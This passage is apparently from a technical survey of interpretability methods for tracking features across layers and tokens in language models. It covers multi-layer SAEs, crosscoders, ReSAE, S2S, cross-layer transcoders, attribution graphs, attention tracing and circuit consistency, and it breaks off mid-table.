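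Droste and colleagues then made a partial check on Gemma-3-4B, between layers 21 and 22, using the public Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries. To save computing time, they tested only the 30,000 candidates with the highest interaction scores, out of 231,198. They found 12,139 strong triples. Both cosines were below 0.7 in 53.6% of these, and below 0.4 in 18.9%.

They also ranked the candidates by cosine and checked what share of these strong triples were in the top 30,000. Ranking by the cosine between update and target recovered 68.2%, while using the cosine between state and target recovered 13.8%, barely above the 13% expected from picking 30,000 candidates at random. So in Gemma, the direction an MLP latent writes in predicts fairly well which latents it affects, but the similarity between the old state and the new one barely helps.

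Droste and colleagues describe the Gemma result as weaker but in the same direction. Their only complete test covers one pair of layers in a small model, with dictionaries they trained themselves. They leave open how much the result depends on the model's size, the layer, the type of SAE, the rules for discarding candidates and the number of triples tested. They have studied only MLP updates so far, so their triples leave out everything that attention brings in from other tokens.

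## One dictionary for many layers

When researchers match separately trained dictionaries, the measured lifetime of a feature depends heavily on the matching rule. They can avoid matching by training one set of latents on several layers, so that latent 500 is the same latent at every depth. But such a dictionary has a built-in assumption about continuity, which differs considerably between the available designs.

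### The same latents at every layer

In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson and colleagues used the simplest method. They trained an ordinary TopK SAE on all layers, with the activation $x_{t,\ell}$ at each token $t$ and layer $\ell$ as a separate training example. The weights are the same for all layers, so a latent responds to the same direction at every layer, but its activation is computed separately at each one. Activations in the last layers have larger norms, so to stop them from dominating training, they standardised the activations and divided the reconstruction error by the variance.

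The experiments mostly used Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The dictionaries had 64 latents for every dimension of the activation, and 32 latents in total were active at a time. They leave 8–11% of the variance unexplained in these models, 21% in Gemma 2 2B and 30% in Llama 3.2 3B. On the three smallest Pythia models, they reconstruct each layer about as well as an SAE trained on that layer alone.

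### How many layers a latent spans

Since layers only add to the residual stream, Lawson and colleagues expected latents to switch on at some layer and stay on from there. To check, they turned each latent's readings at a token into a distribution over layers:

$$P(\ell \mid t, j) = \frac{f_j(x_{t,\ell})}{\sum_{\ell'} f_j(x_{t,\ell'})}$$

If a latent has readings of 0, 3, 1 and 0 at four layers, its distribution over those layers is 0, 0.75, 0.25 and 0. The variance of this distribution is 0.19, and it would be zero if the latent fired at only one layer.

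Over 10 million tokens, the variance in the layer at which a single latent fired, pooled across tokens, was 54–88% of the variance for all latents together. On a single token, a latent's variance was only about 1–10% of its pooled variance. So a latent fires at widely different layers on different tokens, but within a narrow range of layers on any one token. In the prompt that Lawson and colleagues plot, "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave", many more latents fire at just one layer than in the pooled data.

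The small percentages may make these spans look shorter than they are, because variance grows with the square of the span. A latent that fires equally at $n$ consecutive layers has a variance of $(n^2-1)/12$, so one spread evenly over all the layers of a 24-layer model would have a variance of about 48. If the pooled variance is 80% of that, then 1% of the pooled variance corresponds to two or three consecutive layers, 5% to about five and 10% to about seven. In Pythia-70M, which has six layers, even 10% is less than the variance of a latent that fires equally at two consecutive layers. The percentages are also averages, so a mixture of many one-layer latents and a few that span many layers could produce the same figures.

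A latent can stop firing because the feature's direction has changed between layers. To allow for this, Lawson and colleagues repeated the analysis with the tuned lens, a set of linear maps, one per layer, that translate activations into the coordinates of the final layer. Latents then fired at more layers on a single token, as expected if changes in direction had been making them stop early. But the pooled variance dropped to 37–41% of the total, and the overall pattern stayed the same.

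They also checked whether the dictionary had learned a slightly different version of each feature for every layer. Few pairs of latents had similar decoder directions, which is evidence against near copies. But if a feature's direction changes a lot between layers, the dictionary would need several latents with quite different directions to represent it, and this test would miss them. Competition between latents under TopK could also explain the short spans.

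Pooled variance rises with model size, and activations at neighbouring layers are more alike in larger models. However, another measure, the share of layers at which a latent regularly fires, did not rise with model size.

### One code with a direction for each layer

The crosscoder of Lindsey and colleagues is better at following a feature whose direction changes across layers, because each latent has a separate decoder direction at every layer. Its equations are those of the temporal crosscoder, with the layers of one token in place of the tokens of a window. But each latent has only one strength per token, which applies to all the layers. Lawson and colleagues began with a design of this kind, joining the activations from all layers into one long vector, and abandoned it partly because it gave them no separate strength at each layer to plot.

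What a crosscoder offers instead is a profile of each latent over depth, given by the lengths (norms) of its decoder directions. Here is one with invented numbers:

| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the decoder direction | 0.2 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| Typical length of an activation | 10 | 15 | 20 | 30 |
| First row divided by second, with the peak set to 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

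The raw lengths suggest that the feature keeps growing. After dividing by the typical activation length, one would say that the model mainly builds the feature in layer 2 and that it starts to fade in layer 4. (If the activations were already scaled to equal length before training, the division is unnecessary.)

This profile is a property of the dictionary's weights, so it is the same for every token. Suppose the topic of volcanoes is present with strength 4 at all four layers on the token "Volcanoes", because the word itself reveals it. On "erupt", attention brings the topic in at layer 3, so the strengths are 0, 0, 4 and 4. A crosscoder latent that fires with strength 1 on both tokens reconstructs them best with decoder lengths of 2, 2, 4 and 4. This puts the topic at half strength in the first two layers, which is wrong for both tokens. Changing the latent's strength on one token doesn't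 fix this because it scales all four layers together.

As with temporal crosscoders, a separate latent for each possible starting point would show the timing correctly but would require many latents per topic. Another option is to project each layer's activation onto the latent's direction at that layer, which gives a separate reading for every layer on a particular token.

### Crosscoder latents that read only one or two layers

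A broad profile shows which layers a latent writes to, but its activity may depend on far fewer. Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, measured this by setting one layer's activation to zero at the crosscoder's input and recording how much each latent changed. For latent $i$ and layer $\ell$, the average relative change is

$$S_i^{\ell} = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\left|\frac{f_i(x) - f_i(x \text{ without layer } \ell)}{f_i(x) + \epsilon}\right|\,\right]$$

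where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant. (The average presumably covers only tokens on which the latent fires. Otherwise a latent that switched on when a layer was removed would produce an enormous value.) They then define functional coherence as the sum of these changes over all layers divided by the largest one.

Suppose a latent normally has a strength of 10, and removing layers 1 to 4 one at a time changes it to 9, 9, 2 and 10. The relative changes are 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 and 0. Functional coherence is their sum divided by the largest, 1.0 / 0.8 = 1.25, which is close to 1 because the latent depends mostly on layer 3. Norm coherence is the same ratio computed from the latent's decoder lengths at each layer, so it is 4 if all four lengths are equal.

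Demou and colleagues trained crosscoders with 16,384 latents on eight neighbouring middle layers of GPT-2 small, Pythia-410M, Pythia-1.4B and Gemma-2-2B. On Pythia-410M, norm coherence averaged above 7 out of 8, while functional coherence was about 2. They conclude that standard crosscoders largely fail to find features that span several layers.

That conclusion goes further than the measurement, which covers only what the encoder reads. If a feature is equally visible at all eight layers, the encoder can detect it at one and ignore the others, and the decoder can still write it correctly to all eight. One of the paper's examples seems to fit this pattern: a latent for digits with a functional coherence of 1.0 and a norm coherence of 5.8. The digit a token contains may well be readable at most layers. If so, the broad profile is right, and the low functional coherence means only that one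 layer was enough to detect the digit.

Demou and colleagues blame the crosscoder's design for the narrow reading. The weights for different layers are independent of each other, and nothing in the loss discourages a latent from relying on a single layer. Their "fmxcoder" changes both. It replaces the independent weights with products of shared factors:

$$W_{\text{enc}}[j, i, \ell] = \text{Tr}\big(A_j\,B_i\,C_\ell\big)$$

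Here $A_j$, $B_i$ and $C_\ell$ are small matrices for activation dimension $j$, latent $i$ and layer $\ell$, and the trace sums the diagonal of their product. The decoder has the same form. All latents share the layer matrices, so a training step that changes $C_\ell$ affects every latent.

The factorization restricts individual latents very little when the model has as many parameters as a standard crosscoder. For Gemma-2-2B, each latent's matrix $B_i$ has 17,440 entries, compared with 18,432 independent encoder weights per latent in the standard version. The factors therefore probably help mostly by changing how training proceeds.

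Their second change is layer masking, which sets each layer's activation to zero with 5% probability during training, independently for every token. The dictionary must still reconstruct all eight layers. About a third of tokens lose at least one layer. A latent that relies on a single layer fails whenever that layer is missing.

With both changes, functional coherence on Pythia-410M doubled to about 4. Factorised weights alone didn't raise it. The increase is expected because masking trains latents to withstand the same intervention the score uses.

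Probing is a more independent test. For each of six classification tasks, such as identifying a text's language or a review's sentiment, Demou and colleagues picked the single latent that best separated the classes. The table gives the average F1 score of these latents. F1 accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, and a perfect score is 100.

| Model | Single-layer SAE | Standard crosscoder | fmxcoder without masking | fmxcoder with masking |
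|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 65.7 | 67.6 | 78.3 | 73.5 |
| Pythia-410M | 65.0 | 47.4 | 74.3 | 68.1 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 64.6 | 47.0 | 78.4 | 71.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 64.8 | 51.2 | 81.9 | 73.0 |

The version without masking scores best, even though its latents still read from only about two layers on Pythia-410M. So reading from few layers can't be the main reason standard crosscoders do badly at probing. The abstract reports a 10–30 point gain in F1 and a doubling of functional coherence, but no single version achieved both.

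Demou and colleagues also asked GPT-4o mini to judge whether each latent represented a concept or a surface pattern. With masking, it classified 1,195 to 3,319 latents per model as concepts, compared with 128 to 405 in the standard crosscoders. The number of surface latents also rose in three of the four models. The researchers caution that the judge isn't always reliable on this distinction and that each result comes from one training run.

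### Encoding only what each layer adds

A feature that stays in the residual stream for ten layers uses up a latent in ten separate dictionaries. Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *ReSAE*, keep the separate dictionaries but remove what carries over before training them. They choose a few layers and fit a linear map with a constant term from each one to the next. The SAE for the later layer then learns to reconstruct only the part that the map doesn't predict:

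$$r_{m+1} = x_{m+1} - (A_m x_m + c_m)$$

Here $x_m$ is the activation at the $m$-th chosen layer. To reconstruct a whole activation, they apply the map to the previous layer's reconstruction and add the SAE's output:

$$\hat{x}_{m+1} = A_m \hat{x}_m + c_m + \hat{r}_{m+1}$$

If the map carries the volcano topic from layer to layer unchanged, a latent for that topic fires on "Volcanoes" at the first layer and not at later ones. On "erupt", a latent fires only at layer 3. These firings show the layer at which a feature appears on each token, which a crosscoder's profile can't show.

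A feature can still be present when its latent is inactive, however, because the dictionary encodes only departures from the usual change between layers. Suppose the topic feature normally loses half its strength between two layers. If it falls from 4 to 2, as expected, no latent fires. If it stays at 4, the remainder after subtracting the expected 2 is 2, and a latent may fire as though something new had appeared. If it falls to 0, the remainder is −2, and representing that takes a latent pointing in the opposite direction.

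The linear map can also absorb new information. If an MLP adds "France" whenever "Paris" is present, the map can predict "France" from "Paris", and no latent will fire for "France". "What a layer adds" therefore means only what a linear map can't predict from the earlier layer.

Poduval and colleagues compared these dictionaries with ordinary SAEs on Pythia-1.4B, using layers 0, 6, 12 and 18, and on Gemma-2-9B, using layers spaced 4, 6 or 8 apart. Each dictionary had 65,536 latents. Because the layers are so far apart, the dictionaries can locate where a feature appears only to within several layers.

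On Pythia, the new dictionaries explain 78–86% of the variance, compared with 82–90% for ordinary SAEs, but their decoder directions overlap less. When Poduval and colleagues replaced the activations at all four layers with reconstructions made from clean activations, the new dictionaries kept the model's predictions closer to the original. In a live run, where each replacement affects the input to later layers, ordinary SAEs did better with few active latents, and the new dictionaries did better with 160 or 320.

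The difference was larger on Gemma. Replacing the chosen layers in a live run raised the prediction loss by 0.74–1.09 with the new dictionaries and by 1.59–2.37 with ordinary SAEs. Both increases are severe. The geometric mean probability of the correct next token fell to 34–48% of its original value with the new dictionaries and to 9–20% with ordinary SAEs.

Each SAE uses the same number of active latents, but the comparison isn't at equal sparsity. An ordinary reconstruction draws only on its own layer's latents, while a ReSAE reconstruction also contains what the maps pass on from all earlier dictionaries. With seven chosen layers and 160 active latents at each, the last ReSAE reconstruction can draw on 1,120 latents. Giving the ordinary SAEs more active latents at later layers would show how much this matters.

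In other tests, five latents from the new dictionaries predicted labels more accurately than five from ordinary SAEs (90.1% compared with 86.5% on Gemma). But ordinary SAEs were usually better at removing a misleading association without damaging the useful signal. Poduval and colleagues therefore recommend their method for some uses but don't consider it better overall.

### Training each code to predict the next

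Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026), in *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, also give each layer its own dictionary, but they train neighbouring dictionaries to fit together. Their method, S2S, encodes the activation at layer $\ell$ and decodes the result into a prediction of the activation at layer $\ell+1$. It then encodes that prediction with the next layer's encoder and compares the result with the next layer's actual code:

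$$\hat{x}_{\ell+1} = W_{\text{dec}}^{(\ell)} f_\ell + b_{\text{dec}}^{(\ell)}, \qquad \text{loss} = \big\|\text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{(\ell+1)}\hat{x}_{\ell+1} + b_{\text{enc}}^{(\ell+1)}\big) - f_{\ell+1}\big\|^2$$

In the first phase, every dictionary learns to predict the next activation with 64 active latents. The second phase uses the loss above and 32 active latents. This phase starts at the last layer, where the dictionary learns to preserve the model's output, and works back towards the input, holding each finished dictionary fixed.

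To measure how well latents at neighbouring layers correspond, Kaneko and colleagues take the dot product of each latent's decoder direction with every encoder direction at the next layer. This is the connection that comparing two decoder directions leaves out. They then calculate what share of a latent's total connection strength goes to its five strongest targets. They also test how much of the next layer's pre-activations a linear model can predict from the current ones. The results for GPT-2 Large are typical of the eight models they tried:

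| Dictionary | Share of the five strongest targets | Next layer's pre-activations: variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| One encoder shared by all layers | 0.207 | 0.286 |
| Separate SAEs | 0.231 | 0.313 |
| Crosscoder | 0.374 | 0.424 |
| S2S | 0.545 | 0.600 |

Kaneko and colleagues acknowledge that both measures overlap with what S2S trains for. A control started from the same first phase and had the same amount of further training, but kept predicting activations instead of codes. It reached only 0.314 and 0.374, so the gain comes from predicting codes.

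The absolute shares in the table are surprisingly high. GPT-2 Large's activations have 1,280 dimensions, and these dictionaries have 20,480 latents per layer. Two random directions in that space have an average absolute cosine of about 0.022, and 20,480 such values add up to roughly 460. If all the encoder vectors were equally long, even five perfect matches would therefore have a share of only about 1%. Kaneko and colleagues say they computed the shares directly from the weights, so one possible explanation is that a few latents with very large encoder weights are among the strongest targets of almost every latent. That would raise the share even if the latents didn't really correspond. Counting how many different latents appear as strongest targets would show whether this is the cause.

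Comparing the latents' meanings suggests that at least part of the correspondence is real. One language model described 50 latents and their strongest targets, and another judged whether the two descriptions referred to the same concept. It found a match in 72% of S2S pairs, 48% of pairs from SAEs trained to preserve the model's output, and 2% of random S2S pairs.

Following each latent's strongest target from layer to layer gives chains like those from matching. At each step from layer 14 to layer 17 in GPT-2 Large, a latent for praise such as "excellent performance" sends 27–31% of its connection strength to one clear successor. A latent for reported speech splits into one for what someone said and one for who said it. For a latent for local syntax, the successor's share gradually drops from 17% to 7%. These chains come from the weights, so like a crosscoder's profile, they describe the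 dictionary in general and don't show which latents fired on a given token.

S2S latents also gave the strongest steering in 15 of 16 comparisons, all of which held the size of the change in the model's output equal. The sentiment results are easier to interpret than the truthfulness results, because Kaneko and colleagues report a truthfulness accuracy gain of 0.498 for GPT-2 Large without giving a unit. If this is a fraction, accuracy rose by about 50 percentage points, which would be extraordinary for so small a model. If it is in percentage points, the gain is less than one of the 163 test questions.

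### What the design adds and what it hides

In the volcano example, the topic is present at layers 1 to 4 on "Volcanoes" and at layers 3 and 4 on "erupt". The designs would describe these two tokens differently:

| Design | On "Volcanoes" | On "erupt" | Likely distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate SAEs, matched afterwards | Active at layers 1–4 if every match succeeds | Active at layers 3–4 | One missed match turns a lasting feature into two short ones |
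| Multi-layer SAE | Active at layers 1–4 if the direction stays the same | Active at layers 3–4 | A change of direction looks like an ending |
| Crosscoder | One reading for all four layers | One reading for all four layers | The feature seems to be present before it arrives |
| ReSAE | Active at layer 1 only | Active at layer 3 only | A feature that fades as usual looks the same as one that lasts as usual |
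| S2S | A chain of four latents | A chain of two, or a longer one | A latent at layer 2 may already stand for what usually becomes the topic |

S2S may show a feature starting too early because its loss rewards latents for predicting the next layer's code. If the model usually adds the volcano topic to "erupt" at layer 3, a layer 2 latent that only detects "erupt" predicts the topic well. A chain linking that latent to the topic latent at layer 3 would look like a single feature that starts at layer 2, one layer before the model adds the topic.

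Sharing weights doesn't always make features look more continuous. In the comparison by Kaneko and colleagues, the dictionary with one encoder for all layers had the weakest correspondence between neighbouring layers. It was also at a disadvantage, because its 20,480 encoder directions had to cover all 36 layers of GPT-2 Large, while the separate dictionaries had 20,480 for each layer. Lawson and colleagues used four times as many latents per dimension in their multi-layer SAEs, which may be one reason these performed about as well as separate SAEs.

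Nobody has measured how much continuity a crosscoder adds by itself. One could do this by training it on mismatched activations, with the lower layers taken from one token and the upper layers from a token in an unrelated text. No feature can last from the lower to the upper layers in such data, so any latents with broad profiles would be a product of the crosscoder's design. To measure the opposite error, one could train separate dictionaries on the artificial language of Cagnetta and Acevedo, where a direct fit shows which hidden variables are present at each layer, and count how often a latent ends while its variable continues.

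## Tracing how an active feature affects later tokens

How long a latent fires doesn't show whether the model uses its information. A latent can fire for fifty tokens without the model ever using that information, or it may fire on a single token and affect words the model writes much later, because the model can use attention to retrieve information from any earlier token. To find out what a feature does, one has to follow its effects across both tokens and layers. The state-plus-update triples of Droste and colleagues cover one layer at a single token, while an attribution graph covers a whole prompt, from its tokens through all the layers to one predicted token.

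### Replacing the MLPs with latents

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, built attribution graphs at the AI company Anthropic using a dictionary called a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). An SAE rebuilds an activation, while a transcoder predicts an MLP's output from its input, so its latents describe what the MLP computes. In a CLT, each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

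$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}\big), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

Here $x^\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, $a^\ell$ contains the strengths of the latents that read from $x^\ell$, and $\hat{y}^\ell$ is the predicted MLP output. Training minimises the squared error summed over all layers, plus a sparsity penalty.

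Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024. The largest CLT for the research model had 10 million latents, with about 88 active per token, and a normalised error of about 11.5%. The largest for Haiku had 30 million latents, with about 235 active per token, and a normalised error of 21.7%.

Replacing every MLP output with the CLT's prediction gives a replacement model, in which attention still works as usual. For the 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The test used only prompts where the original model was right but less than 80% confident, so the figure may be different for ordinary text, which also includes the easiest tokens and those the model gets wrong.

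To study one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add back the CLT's error at each token and layer, and hold the attention patterns and rescaling factors at their values from the original run. This "local" replacement model produces exactly the original output, but only because of these corrections, so the match is not evidence that it works the same way as the original model.

### Nodes, edges and pruning

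Each latent active at a particular token becomes a node in the graph. There are also nodes for the input tokens, the CLT's errors and the likely output tokens. The edge from a source latent $s$ to a target latent $t$ is the source's strength times a weight, and the edges into a latent add up to its pre-activation $h_t$:

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}, \qquad h_t = \sum_s A_{s \to t}$$

The weight is the sum over all routes from the source's decoder directions to the target's encoder direction, whether directly through the residual stream or through attention heads. These routes are linear because attention and rescaling are held fixed.

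In the volcano example, the topic latent had a strength of 2.2 at "erupt" in layer 2, which could have come from "Volcanoes" through attention or from "erupt" itself. If the example's latents came from a CLT, a graph could separate the two sources. Here are some invented edges into that latent:

| Source | Strength | Weight | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic latent at "Volcanoes", layer 1 | 2.0 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
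| Latent for the word "erupt" at "erupt", layer 1 | 3.0 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| CLT error | – | – | −0.1 |

Without the edge from "Volcanoes", which comes through attention, the pre-activation would be 0.8, below the threshold of 1.0, and the topic latent would stay off. Without the edge from the word itself, "erupt", the pre-activation would be 1.3, so the latent would still fire.

Even a short prompt can have millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues prune the graph. They take the absolute value of every edge and scale the edges into each node to add up to 1. If $A$ is now the matrix of these shares, the influence of one node on another along paths of any length is

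$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

In the example, the "Volcanoes" edge has a share of 1.4 / 2.4, or 58%. If the topic latent at "erupt" provides half of the input to the predicted word, "Volcanoes" has an influence of 29% along this path. Pruning keeps the nodes with the most influence on the output. It typically removes about 90% of the nodes and reduces the explained behaviour by 20%. *Circuit-Tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) introduced a library for finding such circuits.

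A CLT graph is less informative about how long a feature lasts across layers. Ameisen and colleagues gave the 18-layer model an analogy to complete with Copenhagen's country. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the graph had a path of length seven consisting only of Copenhagen features. The CLT collapsed this path into features at layer 1, which makes the graph easier to read but hides the computation that maintains the feature across layers. In many models the residual stream grows exponentially with depth, so a feature written early becomes weaker relative to the rest of the stream unless later layers amplify it. A single feature that seems to last across layers may therefore depend on repeated amplification.

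### Checking a graph against the model

A graph describes the local replacement model, so conclusions drawn from it about the original model are hypotheses. To test them, Ameisen and colleagues change a latent's strength, put the result into the original model and check whether later latents and the output respond as predicted. They clamp the MLP outputs over a range of layers to values calculated beforehand, because adding the latent's contribution at every layer could count its effect twice.

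Clamping nearly guarantees part of the test's result. Suppose latent A excites B, and B excites C. If we suppress A, the fall in B follows almost directly from the weights used to draw the graph. The informative results are whether C also falls and whether the model's output changes.

Over 20 prompts, the influence of one latent on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablation. Ameisen and colleagues also disturbed the local replacement model and the original model in the same way. One layer later, the resulting changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 but a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The differences grew considerably over further layers, so long chains in a graph are less trustworthy than short ones.

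Setting a latent to zero often doesn't change the output, so the experiments often push it to a negative multiple of its original strength, typically in the range of layers where this has the largest effect. The results are reasonable evidence for the direction of an effect, but not for its size when the model runs without intervention.

### A rhyme chosen before the line

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. One prompt was a request for a rhyming couplet starting with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

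Lindsey and colleagues traced the rhyme "rabbit", at the end of the second line, back through the graph to the line break. They had expected the model to choose the rhyme when it reached the end of the second line. Latents for the sound of "it", active on the last word of the first line, excited latents for "rabbit" and "habit" on the newline token, before the model had written any of the second line. These in turn excited latents at the end of the second line that promote the word "rabbit".

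The candidate-word latents fire on only one token, the newline, but they affect the whole line. The graph for "like", the fourth word, contains the same "rabbit" latents, which excite latents that fire before comparisons. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" latents, the model reworded the line to lead up to "habit" instead.

They also injected latents for "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and in 70% of cases the model ended its line with the injected word. (One of the lines printed as a success ends in "hare" after a "rabbit" injection, so the count may be slightly generous.)

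Steering changed the last word only when applied at the newline token. This suggests that the model reads the plan from that token when processing later ones, rather than carrying it forward in the same form. But Ameisen and colleagues describe holding attention patterns fixed in their interventions. If this experiment did the same, the attention heads at the end of the line had to keep attending to the same tokens as before, so a word injected elsewhere was unlikely to reach them. The result would then show where the model normally reads its plan, but not that it would ignore a plan placed elsewhere.

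The case is also a selected example. Lindsey and colleagues found latents for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the others, either the CLT lacked the right latents or the model didn't plan ahead. They estimate that their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try.

Ma and Rui later looked for the same behaviour in open models in *Where's the Plan?*, testing Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 at more than ten sizes. In all three families, a linear probe could read the coming rhyme from activations at the line break, and the signal was stronger in larger models. But when they patched activations, they found that only Gemma-3-27B relied on this information. The other models apparently don't use it at the line break.

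*What's the plan?* reports that steering can change the rhyme in many models. Steering shows that a model can respond to an added signal, while patching tests whether the model depends on the signal it already has, so the two methods can give different results without contradiction.

*(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* uses a stricter definition of planning, in which a representation must help cause both the planned word and the earlier words that prepare for it. For example, a latent for "accountant" might make the model write "an" instead of "a". The "rabbit" latents would qualify because they affect the earlier word "like". The paper reports that planning over long stretches is rare, even in large models, although picking out a rhyme in advance is common.

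### What fixed attention leaves out

In the volcano example, the weight of 0.7 from "Volcanoes" to "erupt" might be the product of an attention weight of 0.5 and an overlap of 1.4 between the copied direction and the target's encoder. The graph treats the attention weight as fixed, so it shows that the topic moved from one token to the other but not why the head at "erupt" attended to "Volcanoes". Similarly, the rhyme graph shows that the plan reached the end of the line but not why the model attended to the line break.

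Ameisen and colleagues give examples where the main thing to explain is why the model attended to a particular earlier token, which the graph doesn't show. In one, a text mentions Aunt Sally, and a later sentence breaks off after "Aunt". Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally", and the graph traces the word back to the earlier "Sally", but doesn't show that the model attended to that token because "Aunt" came before it. In another, the model answers a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War with "B". The graph traces the answer to the letter B in the list of options, but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct.

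A latent's only effect on later tokens may be to change where heads attend. There would be no edge for this effect, and interventions that hold attention fixed would not show it either, so the latent would appear to have no effect on later tokens.

### Explaining attention with pairs of latents

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, addressed this gap four months later. An attention head gives each earlier token a score, which measures how well that token (the key) matches what the current token (the query) is looking for. A function called the softmax then turns the scores into attention weights. Leaving out normalisation and any direct effect of position, the score is

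$$x_q^\top W_{QK}\, x_k = \sum_{i,j} a_i^{(q)} a_j^{(k)}\, \big(v_i^\top W_{QK}\, v_j\big) + \text{terms with biases and errors}$$

where $x_q$ and $x_k$ are the residual-stream vectors at the query and key tokens, $a$ the strengths of their active latents and $v$ the latents' decoder directions. The score is therefore a sum over pairs, each with one latent from the query and one from the key. With 100 active latents at each token, that makes 10,000 pairs for a single head and a single pair of tokens, so Kamath and colleagues sort them by size.

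They also calculate "head loadings", which measure how much each attention head contributed to each edge. This is hard with a CLT because the number of possible routes through attention heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two latents. So they switched to SAEs on the residual stream at every layer, which means each edge crosses only one layer. With this setup, however, edges through MLPs are no longer linear and may hold only for the particular prompt.

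For Aunt Sally, they found that attention heads work in two steps. At the first mention, heads match latents for first names at "Sally" with latents for titles at "Aunt", and copy to "Sally" the information that this is an aunt's name. At the second "Aunt", other heads attend to "Sally" by matching names in general and names of aunts and uncles in particular. Removing the latents for aunts' and uncles' names from the key side of these heads made the model predict generic aunt names instead. The information copied to "Sally" can therefore be used at a later token without persisting on the tokens in between.

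In the multiple-choice case, attention heads respond to latents that represent correct answers and are active on the tokens of option B. When Kamath and colleagues weakened these latents on option B and added them to another option, the model's answer changed.

The Aunt Sally experiment required intervening on roughly 3–10% of heads. Freezing the attention patterns of the other heads cut the number needed for the same effect by more than half, presumably because unfrozen heads can compensate when others stop attending. So experiments with fixed attention can make a model look more dependent on one route than it is.

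The method explains a head's attention scores better than it explains how the head distributes its attention. Suppose a head gives three earlier tokens scores of 4, 2 and 0. The softmax gives the first token about 87% of the attention. If the second token's score rises to 4, the first token's share drops to about 50%, although its own score and the pairs that contribute to it haven't changed. Explaining this drop requires looking at the competing tokens as well. Kamath and colleagues can calculate the pairs for these tokens, but have no automatic way to find the inhibitory effects that matter.

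The method also doesn't capture the effect of position, which many models bring into the attention score separately from the residual stream. If a text mentions several aunts, for example, one might expect the head to favour the most recent. Kamath and colleagues left this for future work, which limits what the method can show about how far back a model attends.

Other methods approach the same problem without starting from SAE latents. Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, look for low-dimensional signals that cause a head to attend to a token. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) divides the query-key space into interpretable parts and calculates how much of an attention score those parts leave unexplained.

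### Latents just before "wait"

Reasoning models write long solutions before they answer, and "wait" often marks the point where they change course. TempBench tests whether dictionaries can detect such backtracking. *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* (Troitskii, Pal and colleagues, 2025) instead examines which latents make the word more or less likely. The paper studies DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B using a crosscoder with 32,768 latents. The crosscoder reconstructs layer 15 of this model and of its base model together, so it connects the two models at a single token and layer.

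For each latent $j$, they estimated how much its contribution at the last token before "wait" raised the probability of that word:

$$\hat{m}_j = f_j\,\big(d_j \cdot \nabla_x M\big)$$

$M$ is the combined probability of all spellings of "wait", and the gradient $\nabla_x M$ measures how that probability responds to small changes in the activation. They averaged the results over 620 texts and kept the 50 latents that raised the probability most and the 50 that lowered it most. The first group mostly fired on "wait" and "But" in backtracking passages. The second group fired where the model started again or concluded.

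Troitskii and colleagues then steered with each of the 100 latents at ten strengths, using one prompt about finding three primes that add up to 100. Adding latents that lower the probability of "wait" delayed the word considerably, as expected. But adding latents that raise its probability also delayed the word slightly, which they attribute to steering too hard. At the highest strength, the added vector is 1.5 times as long as the activation, but the gradient describes only the effect of small changes.

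They also steered with four of the latents, for only the first 100 tokens, on 100 math problems where the model had used "wait". The model had originally solved 81 of these. With three latents, accuracy was between 79% and 84%, and with the fourth it fell to 61%. All four made the solutions longer, by a median of 310 to 526 tokens. Steering for 100 tokens can thus affect the text long afterwards. The feature doesn't have to stay active for this to happen, because the words changed by steering remain in the context and affect later tokens.

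The attribution covers only one token, so it shows which latents matter just before "wait" but not when the model began to change course. Repeating the calculation 5, 20 and 100 tokens earlier would show how far back one can detect the change.

### Does the same circuit appear on other prompts?

A circuit is a set of model parts that together cause a behaviour. An attribution graph describes a circuit for a single prompt and may not apply to others. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) tested whether circuits are consistent across examples of a task and specific to that task. It used five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters and six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions.

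For each of 1,000 examples per task, they ranked the parts of the model by their estimated effect on the answer and kept the top 10% as that example's set. The task's circuit consists of the parts that appear in at least half of these sets. Reuse is the average share of an example's set that belongs to the task's circuit. To test specificity, they removed circuits and measured accuracy on 200 other examples. The specificity gap is the accuracy a task loses when its own circuit is removed, minus the average it loses when another task's circuit is removed.

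They did this once with attention heads and whole MLPs as the parts, and once with individual MLP neurons. They estimated effects with two methods, EAP-IG and RelP.

| Parts | Median reuse, EAP-IG | Median reuse, RelP | Specificity gap, EAP-IG | Specificity gap, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
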